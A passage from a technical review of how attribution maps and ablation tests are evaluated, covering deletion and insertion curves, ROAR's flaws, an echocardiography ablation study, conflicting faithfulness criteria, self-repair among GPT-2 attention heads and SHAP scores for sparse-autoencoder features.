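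The same paper introduces a setting, $\tau$, that controls how far relevance concentrates on the largest contributions. Each share becomes proportional to the contribution raised to the power $1/\tau$. Versions with a low $\tau$ and some other changes were slightly more sensitive to the weights than the standard rule. The two-unit example suggests why. With $\tau=0.5$, its columns become about $(0.84,0.16)$ and $(0.31,0.69)$, so each layer multiplies the gap by 0.54 instead of 0.3, though the gap still vanishes in a deep enough network. The low-$\tau$ maps were also more concentrated on the labelled object, which is a test of plausibility, but older relevance rules did better on tests of faithfulness.

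*Playing the Network Backward* also revises the randomisation test, by comparing the routes that relevance takes through the network instead of the finished maps. A backward rule gives each route $\zeta$ from the output to the input a probability, $P(\zeta)$ in the trained network and $Q(\zeta)$ in the randomised one. The Hellinger distance between them is

$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_\zeta\sqrt{P(\zeta)\,Q(\zeta)}},$$

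which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks share no routes. The distance jumped as soon as the first layer was random, even where the maps stayed similar. The backward calculation therefore did depend on the weights, and the information was lost when many routes ending at the same pixel were added together. That helps to locate the fault, but the user still receives a map that hardly depends on what the network learned. The distance also has limits as a test. It ignores the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and for the relevance rule on VGG-16 it is already 1 between two photographs of the same class in the same trained network, which leaves no room for it to rise.

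## Do attributions agree with tests that remove the input features?

Randomising a network's weights shows whether a map depends on the network. It doesn't show whether the network depends on the features that the map highlights. An ablation test checks this more directly: an analyst removes the features and measures how the output changes. However, an attribution and an ablation test can disagree even when both are correct. Consider

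$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$$

at the input $(1,1)$, with $(0,0)$ as the baseline. Either feature is enough to bring the output to 1. Deleting one of them therefore changes nothing, while deleting both lowers the output by 1. Whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

Two other models have the same Shapley values at this input but respond differently to deletion:

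| Model | Shapley values | Drop after deleting one feature | Drop after deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$ | ½, ½ | 0 | 1 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | ½, ½ | ½ | 1 |
| $x_1x_2$ | ½, ½ | 1 | 1 |

The drop after a single deletion matches the Shapley value in the additive model. It is smaller than the Shapley value in the first model, where either feature can replace the other, and larger in the third, where each feature has an effect only when the other is present.

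### Deletion and insertion curves

Most removal tests delete features in groups, in the order that the attribution ranks them. A deletion curve starts from the full input, removes the highest-ranked feature, then the next, and records the output at each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked features, $x_{\setminus S}$ the input with the features in $S$ replaced, and $x_S$ the input with everything except $S$ replaced. The areas under the two curves are

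$$\text{Del}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}f(x_{\setminus S_k}),\qquad \text{Ins}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}f(x_{S_k}).$$

A good ranking should have a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. Sarpong and Commey point out that neither curve requires a person to mark the right answer on the input.

Two related measures score a selected set of features $R$, such as the words that an explanation highlights in a text. DeYoung and colleagues introduced them in 2020 for language models:

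$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after deleting a set of features, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting all the other features, so lower is better. In the model $\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$, the set containing only $x_1$ has the best possible sufficiency, 0, and the worst possible comprehensiveness, also 0.

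These measures can also disagree about which of two explanations is better. Suppose an image classifier gives "bicycle" a score of 1 if both wheels are visible, 0.6 if the frame is visible but both wheels are not, and 0 otherwise. For a picture with all three parts, the Shapley values are 0.4 for the frame and 0.3 for each wheel. The frame has the highest Shapley value, but it is the only part that the analyst can delete without changing the classifier's score.

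| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, wheel, wheel | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.6, 0.6, 1 | **0.73** |
| Wheel, frame, wheel | 0.6, 0, 0 | **0.20** | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.53 |
| Wheel, wheel, frame | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.40 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |

The ranking that follows the Shapley values does better on the insertion test, while one that starts with a wheel does better on the deletion test. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict in the same way when applied to single parts. Deleting a wheel lowers the score more than deleting the frame does, but the frame alone preserves more of the score than a wheel alone.

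Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, identify when one ranking can be best at every size. The best set of $k$ features must always lie inside the best set of $k+1$. The bicycle example fails this condition because the best single part is the frame and the best pair is the two wheels. The paper also uses a different deletion curve, which removes the lowest-ranked features first. That curve is the insertion curve in reverse, so it adds no information unless the two curves replace missing features differently. They do by convention, because deletion sets pixels to zero and insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image.

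Møller and colleagues then train a second network to produce rankings that directly maximise the insertion area. The network is fast and scores well on several other tests. But a high score on a test that the method was trained to optimise is weak evidence that the test measures the right thing.

### Unfamiliar inputs

When a classifier fails on an image with some pixels greyed out, the cause may be the missing information or the fact that the image looks unlike anything in an ordinary training set. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much the unfamiliar appearance matters. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels in each image were replaced with the average colour. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%.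 Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, but the original network could not use it.

Their remedy, Remove And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
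4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better attribution method.

The team repeated this for 18 attribution methods, five levels of removal and three datasets (ImageNet, birds and food), with five new networks each time. For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the trained model.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal, and they did no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad also did worse than random, and when applied to the gradient or Integrated Gradients, it did worse than a single unsmoothed map. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. These were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Squaring a single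 map helped only a little, so ignoring the signs of the scores does not explain most of the improvement. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) also note, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, that Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP score relatively low on removal tests despite the axioms they satisfy. This can happen even when the attributions are calculated exactly, because none of the axioms requires a good deletion curve. In the bicycle example, exact Shapley values fail to give the best deletion ranking.

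Retraining also changes what the test measures. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which four carried information about the label and all 16 shared a common source of noise. They tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, but the original linear model did use the 12 features to subtract the shared noise from the other four. The test without retraining correctly detected that dependence. ROAR instead measured how much accuracy a new model loses without the features, and that depends on the data as much as on the model being explained.

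Redundancy affects ROAR too. If the same information appears in two places, a retrained network can switch to the second when the first is removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking for sudden drops in accuracy across several levels of removal.

### Scores that depend on the shape of the mask

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR gives better scores to masks that remove connected areas, whether or not those areas have anything to do with the model. On a dataset of bird photographs, they compared deleting random pixels with deleting one random rectangle of the same total area, neither of which uses the model.

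| Share of image removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can recover much of what lies under scattered gaps, but not under a large rectangle. The random rectangle therefore counts as a much better explanation than the random pixels by ROAR's standard.

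Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps before running the ROAR test. Blurring does not use the model, so it cannot add information about it, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. The main exception was Grad-CAM, probably because its maps are already coarse. Taking the maximum over small neighbourhoods improved the score in 74 of the 81 comparisons. Before any blurring, the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods.

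The blurring result is less damaging than it first appears, because blurring might make a noisy map more accurate. Similarly, averaging several noisy thermometer readings adds no information about the temperature but can give a better estimate than any one reading. This defence does not apply to the random rectangle, which contains no information about the model. Part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad also probably comes from removing whole objects, although the experiments do not show how much.

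Song and colleagues also give a two-feature example in which a worse explanation gets a better score. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent coin flips, and let the label equal $x_1$. Suppose a poorly trained model relies on $x_2$, and an attribution correctly ranks $x_2$ first. ROAR removes $x_2$, and a new model can still predict the label perfectly from $x_1$. If a fixed rule always ranks $x_1$ first, ROAR removes $x_1$ instead, and the new model can only guess. The fixed rule therefore gets the better score, even though it has no connection to the model being explained.

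*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a retrained network can also learn from the mask itself. If masking based on a good map removes exactly the area of a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole, which may keep accuracy high. A variant called ROAD hides the outline by filling the gaps with noisy values interpolated from their surroundings, but it still favors smooth masks. In the tests by Song and colleagues, blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

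Park and colleagues also show that ROAR can fail to separate two different attributions. If two images differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another, and either difference is enough for a classifier to tell them apart, accuracy falls only after both pixels are removed. ROAR's result is therefore the same whichever pixel a method ranks first. Their alternative, GOAR, shifts each image a little in the direction opposite to its attribution, then uses an image generator to make the result look realistic. This avoids deleting whole pixels, but it treats an attribution as a direction in which to move the image, which is natural for a gradient but much less so for a list of contributions.

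### The heart-ultrasound study

Deletion curves and ROAR remove only the features that an attribution ranks highly. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, instead removed a region that medical experts had traced. They studied networks that use ultrasound videos of the heart to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Researchers usually judge attribution maps for these networks by overlap, the fraction of the highlighted area that lies inside the expert's tracing of the ventricle. High overlap is supposed to mean that the network relies on the same region a cardiologist would.

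The study compared VideoMAE, a transformer, with R(2+1)D, a convolutional network, both trained on the same adult videos. R(2+1)D was more accurate, with an average validation error of 4.69 against 6.82 for VideoMAE. Han and Kim made attribution maps for VideoMAE with a method that combines attention and gradients, and for R(2+1)D with Grad-CAM. They divided each frame into a 7-by-7 grid and counted the top 30% of cells as highlighted. They measured the chance level of overlap with the ventricle by scoring random maps in the same way, rather than assuming that it equals the ventricle's share of the image.

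Next, they replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames of a clip with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. This destroyed the structure of the region but kept its typical brightness. Filling it with black would have created an artefact to which the network might respond. As a control, they did the same to an equally large region outside both the ventricle and the highlighted area. The measure of dependence for each case was

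$$u=|\text{EF}_{\text{ventricle replaced}}-\text{EF}_0|-|\text{EF}_{\text{control replaced}}-\text{EF}_0|,$$

where $\text{EF}_0$ is the original estimate. The expert tracing might also have missed something that the network uses and the map correctly highlights. To check, Han and Kim separately replaced the highlighted cells that lay outside the ventricle.

| | VideoMAE, adults | R(2+1)D, adults | R(2+1)D, children |
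|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle, relative to chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Cases in which neither region moved the prediction | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those cases, relative to chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| AUC of overlap as a predictor of dependence | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The two adult networks differ by 18% in how much their attributions overlap with the ventricle, but in the ablation test R(2+1)D depends on the ventricle three times as strongly as VideoMAE. Both measures rank the two networks in the same order. For R(2+1)D, however, they rank the age groups in opposite orders, with higher overlap but lower dependence for the children's videos.

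The last row shows how well overlap identifies the individual cases in which the network depends on the ventricle more than usual. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so for VideoMAE a high overlap does not indicate whether the ventricle mattered to a given prediction. For R(2+1)D, overlap is a weak guide. Random variation in the replacement pixels does not explain this. Han and Kim repeated the ablations with fresh pixels and new control regions, and estimated the reliability of the measurements at 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

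The result depended heavily on how many frames Han and Kim altered. The experts had traced the ventricle in only two frames of each video. When Han and Kim replaced it in just those two frames for VideoMAE, the prediction moved by 0.0173, against 0.0182 for the control region, and in 95% of cases neither region mattered. When they replaced it in all 32 frames, the effect was twice that of the control. The two-frame test alone would have wrongly suggested that the network ignores the ventricle, because the other 30 frames were enough for the network to make its estimate, much as one feature is enough in $\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$.

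The same caution applies to the 62% of cases in which replacing neither region changed VideoMAE's prediction. Han and Kim replaced the ventricle and the other highlighted cells separately. If the network can use either one, neither replacement will have much effect, and only replacing both at once would reveal the dependence. Han and Kim also acknowledge that the network might get equivalent information from the heart muscle around the ventricle, or from the region's position and brightness, which their replacement left largely intact.

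This study tests both the maps and the practice of scoring them by overlap, and its results cannot fully separate the two. Overlap compares a map with a tracing without using the network. The scoring always selects the top 30% of cells, even when all the scores are tiny. A map could therefore get a high overlap by faithfully showing that the ventricle matters slightly more than anything else when nothing matters much. The two networks also had different attribution methods, which may explain part of the difference in overlap. The study gives good reason to stop treating overlap as evidence of what a network uses, but it does not show that every map with high overlap is unfaithful.

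### Criteria that rank explanations differently

Removal tests can contradict each other even without technical faults such as unfamiliar inputs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine eight published criteria and sort them by what they demand of an explanation:

- **Correspondence.** The scores should predict how much the output changes. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation belong here.
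- **Dependence.** Disturbing the important features should change the output. Comprehensiveness is one example.
- **Retained support.** The important features should be enough to keep the output high, or disturbing the others should leave it unchanged. Sufficiency and the insertion area belong here.

They prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank two explanations of the same prediction in the opposite order to another of these metrics. For example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the frame and the wheel in opposite orders.

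Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, is the average squared error of the scores as predictions. If $I$ is the change made to the input, then

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The answer depends on which changes the analyst tries. For $\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, we can compare the Shapley values $(½,½)$ with the occlusion scores $(0,0)$:

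| Changes tried | Infidelity of (½, ½) | Infidelity of (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | ¼ | 0 |
| Remove both features | 0 | 1 |
| All three removals, equally often | ⅙ | ⅓ |

Each explanation is exact for one kind of removal and wrong for the other. No pair of scores has zero error across all three removals. The best pair is $(⅓,⅓)$, which neither method produces.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation should be accurate about the model, but a list of scores doesn't make clear what about the model it is meant to describe. That has to be decided from the explanation's purpose. Their example is US lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed grouping related features into factors, computing Shapley values against an approved reference applicant, and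 naming the factors with the largest values.

Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors have Shapley values of 2 each, so a notice listing the two largest reasons would include only missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

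Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. When either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule that handles both cases, but they argue that the reference applicant should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the rejected applicant fell short of it. The Wells Fargo procedure allows that choice, although its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

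Their account explains why careful researchers can use different criteria, but it does not justify choosing a criterion because it gives a convenient answer. ROAR scores a random rectangle above random pixels. If the aim is to learn about the model, this is a measurement error rather than the result of a different purpose for explanations. Some criteria may also be too noisy. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, compared how several faithfulness measures rank the same methods. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any of the others and failed to separate the methods reliably.

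### Fifteen methods and nine measures

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) is one of the largest recent comparisons. It tested 15 attribution methods with nine measures on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, using photographs of everyday objects, pets and flowers. Five of the measures concern faithfulness, three check whether the attribution map points at the labelled object, and one checks whether the map changes when a different class is being explained. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

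| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Similarity of maps for two classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.191 | 0.202 | −0.006 | 0.87 |
| Deconvolution | 0.130 | 0.093 | −0.001 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.031 | 0.49 |
| Gradient times input | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.055 | 0.54 |
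| Integrated Gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.040 | 0.271 | 0.151 | 0.30 |

Guided Grad-CAM ranked last on deletion but third on insertion. On the pet images, the contrast was similar when pixels were ranked by gradient size, which gave the best insertion area, 0.396, but the third-worst deletion area. Taking the gradient's sign into account lowered the insertion area to 0.177.

Deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, produces almost the same map for every class. On the pet photographs, its deletion area was 0.193, against 0.194 for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. Judged by a deletion test alone, a map that barely depends on the class would therefore score about as well as a standard attribution. Deconvolution also placed its highest-scoring pixel on the labelled object in 78% of images, averaged over ImageNet and the pets. Removing pixels from the object is often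 enough to damage a prediction, whether or not the map reflects how the network told one class from another.

The measures sometimes agreed. When Kavak and Wachinger averaged results across datasets and networks, their own method, which averages Integrated Gradients over 16 baselines of random noise, ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. The design of the tests may have helped it. All the removal tests replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour, which for ImageNet is close to mid-grey. The noise baselines also average to mid-grey, whereas standard Integrated Gradients starts from black. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju had already found that removal tests favour methods that perturb the input in the same way. However, the noise baselines also produced maps that differed more between classes, and that measure does not involve replacing pixels.

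Attributions and removal tests can also agree well. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) examined networks that make predictions from relational databases, where the features are columns in linked tables. Deleting one column at a time often ranked the columns similarly to Shapley-based methods, and the methods that agreed had similar scores on removal tests. A method that learns a mask over the columns behaved differently. We would expect this agreement between deletion and Shapley-based methods if most columns acted roughly independently, although similar rankings partly guarantee similar removal scores.

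### What an ablation test can settle

An ablation test measures only how much a particular output changes when specific features take specific replacement values. If replacing a region changes a prediction far more than replacing a comparable control region, the prediction depends on something in that region, regardless of what an attribution map shows.

If removing features changes nothing, that is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model can do without them while the rest are in place. To find out whether the model ignores them, the analyst also has to remove them together with any features that might substitute for them. Trying every combination is impractical when there are many features, so the analyst needs some idea of which ones could be substitutes. In the ultrasound videos, the neighbouring frames were obvious candidates.

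A test can decide between two attributions only after we specify what their scores mean. If a score of ½ means that deleting the feature lowers the output by ½, a single run on $\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$ refutes it. If it means that the feature gets half the credit for the difference from the baseline, deleting that feature alone cannot confirm or refute it.

Removing inputs also doesn't show how the model computed its output. Two networks can respond identically to every deletion but use different internal computations, and researchers can investigate those differences only by intervening on the networks' internal parts.

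## What happens when parts of a network compensate for one another?

Researchers can also remove an internal part of a network and measure how the output changes. The result is harder to interpret than when they remove an input feature, because removing an internal part changes the input to later parts, and some of the resulting changes in what those parts do can offset the loss. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important part look unimportant.

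### Attention heads and the indirect-object task

The best-studied case of compensation is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Each head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones and adds the result to a running total, the residual stream, which every later layer takes as input. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

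In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They mainly measured the answer margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. It was positive for 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others steer later heads away from the repeated name. Three "name movers" then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. These are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head, both from zero. Two "negative name movers", 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the name but lower its logit. When the researchers removed the name movers, several other heads that normally contribute little, which they called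 "backup name movers", copied the name instead.

### Removing the main heads and their backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the eight known backup heads hide. They removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, first one at a time and then together. The intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single-head effects | Effect of removing them together |
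|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together lowered the margin by almost twice the sum of the drops from removing each head alone. For a random set of 11 heads, the combined drop was about equal to the sum of the individual drops.

Removing the name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, which makes them look minor, but they directly added 2.52 to it in the intact model. After their removal, the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The other 133 heads, which together had lowered the margin by 0.77, now raised it by 0.39. The known backups therefore account for only about half of the recovery among the heads.

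To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backups at their usual outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

### A conditional test for backups

A small formula shows why scores from the intact model can miss a backup. Let $q$ be 1 if the name movers are present and 0 if not, and let $b$ be the activation of a backup, normally 1:

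$$f(q,b)=q+(1-q)\,b.$$

With the name movers present, the output is 1 whatever $b$ is, so the gradient with respect to $b$ is $1-q=0$ and deleting the backup has no effect. The same is true of a head with no role in the task. But if the name movers are removed first, deleting the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0. Gong and colleagues use this construction to prove that a head's activation, gradient and single-removal effect in the intact model may not be enough to tell a backup from an irrelevant head.

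Their test therefore measures each head twice:

1. Remove a candidate head from the intact model and record the size of the change in the output, $E_u$.
2. Remove the name movers together and use the resulting model as the new starting point.
3. Remove the candidate from this model as well and record the size of the further change, $E_{u\mid S}$, where $S$ is the set of name movers.
4. Rank the candidates by the growth in their effect, $E_{u\mid S}-E_u$.

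The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability that the intact model gives each token. This measure includes changes to every token, so the test does not require a known right answer.

The ranking separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model gave 0.603, and the best gradient-based score gave 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, because that ranking also favours heads that were important all along. The result also depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in their effect on the output. Removing those trios instead gave an AUC of about 0.40.

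Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups. Some of the others may be backups that nobody had identified, since holding the top eight at their usual outputs lowered the margin by 0.90, more than holding the known backups did. The evidence beyond this task is weaker. In 12 tests covering four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the growth score had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the amount of repair each head did.

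### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent self-repair occurs because some later parts of a network constantly counteract an earlier part, and removing the earlier part removes the effect they were counteracting. This explanation is simpler than one in which backup parts wait until another part fails.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy model that allows both erasure and self-repair. In erasure, a later part always subtracts what an earlier part adds. In self-repair, the later part adds nothing until something disturbs the earlier part, and then supplies the missing amount. The table shows a partial version of each.

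| Case | Earlier part | Later part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant opposition, intact | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| Constant opposition, earlier part removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Backup, earlier part removed | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A later part of a network can compensate for an earlier part by constantly opposing it or by switching on when it is removed. If the earlier part contributes 10 and removing it raises the later part's contribution by 8, the output falls by only 2 under either mechanism. Complete removal therefore can't distinguish the two, but gradually weakening the earlier part can. Constant opposition shrinks in proportion to the earlier part's contribution, while a part that switches on should show a jump.

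Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, the team found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

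They then varied the core's signal. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, a dose of $\lambda$ sets it to

$$a(\lambda)=\frac{a+a'}{2}+\lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and a dose of −1 swaps in the partner's value. At each dose, the team also replaced the activation of a later unit with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how far the margin for the right answer fell. This fall is the later unit's contribution, $E_r$. Between doses of −1 and 1 it was close to a straight line:

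$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. One Gemma neuron has a slope of −0.73 and an average intercept of −0.22. In the undisturbed model it contributes about −0.9, so it works against the right answer. It contributes −0.2 at a dose of 0 and 0.5 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who compared only the undisturbed model with the swapped one would see the neuron's contribution change from negative to positive, and might conclude that the neuron had started to compensate for the disturbance.

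Of the 81 later units tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays, and 13 had no reliable slope. This ratio may not hold for other units, because the team chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variation at doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model. Curves fitted those doses better, so the straight line is an approximation. Slopes also tended to be steeper in units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output, which suggests that the connection exists before anyone intervenes.

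The dose scale also shows that "removing" a neuron can mean different things. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which reverses and doubles the signal, and a dose of 2 for the false statement, which strengthens the usual signal. Replacing the activation with its average over many statements gives a dose of 0 only if that average is 2. Wang and colleagues had already found that setting heads to zero gave noisy results, and used averages instead.

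### Where the two accounts conflict

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant parts that removal activates. Ahmad and colleagues hold that the connection already operates in the intact model and that removal only makes it visible. They tested this on the indirect-object task by swapping the signals of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 between sentences with the two names exchanged. Of the ten heads they studied in the last two layers, seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. Five of the other six, which Ahmad and colleagues list as backups, had much shallower slopes. The backups already help a little in the intact model and help more as the name movers weaken, so a negative slope does not mean that a head opposes the right answer in the intact model.

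Some of the data from Gong and colleagues fit the dose account well. When they weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0% above normal. It grew by nearly the same amount at each step, with no sign of a switch.

The findings on head 10.6 are harder to reconcile. Gong and colleagues present it as a clear example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution to the margin triples from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of −0.012 for the same head, with a standard error of 0.007, so they could not distinguish it from zero. They also state that a part would contradict their account if it had almost no connection to the core in the intact model but activated under ablation.

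Head 10.6 may not be such a part, because the two studies measured different things. Gong and colleagues set three heads to zero and recorded what 10.6 added directly to the logits. Ahmad and colleagues swapped two heads and recorded the total effect of 10.6, including through later layers. The extra head, 10.0, cannot explain the difference in what 10.6 computes, because heads in the same layer do not receive one another's output. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the slopes with the reference convention from their true-or-false task, all ten heads followed the rule. Applying both measurements to 10.6 under the same partial removals would help settle the question.

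Other evidence suggests that constant opposition is common but not universal. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream when nothing has been removed. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The five include all four families in the true-or-false experiments. GPT-2 did not show the pattern, so results from the larger models may not carry over to its indirect-object heads. The dose account explains the gradual responses better than a switch does, but the evidence does not yet show that it covers every case of self-repair.

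### SHAP on sparse-autoencoder features

A single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its score hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activations into more specific pieces. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and approximates an activation vector $h$ as

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset and most of the amounts $a_i$ are zero for any given text. Each direction is a feature, and researchers try to match it with a concept such as praise or a place name. They can then change $a_i$, rebuild $h$ and let the model continue from there.

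Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP scores for autoencoder features predict the effects of changing those features. They used film-review sentences and an autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the features whether a review is positive. They then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's predictions and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences.

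For the comparison, they "steered" GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time at the last token and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The test covered 116 features that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had a non-zero weight in a linear probe. The table gives rank correlations between scores and steering effects, first ignoring signs and then including them.

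| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weight in the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural-network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |

SHAP only weakly predicted which features had large effects, and it did not reliably predict whether an effect was positive or negative. The probe's own weights predicted the sign much better. On the neural-network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a form of gradient times input correlated more strongly with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than any of them did with the steering effects. Agreement among these methods was therefore poor evidence that they were right about GPT-2.

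The failure on direction has a partly arithmetical explanation. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, the average SHAP score is

$$\Phi_j=w_j(\bar x_j-\mu_j),$$

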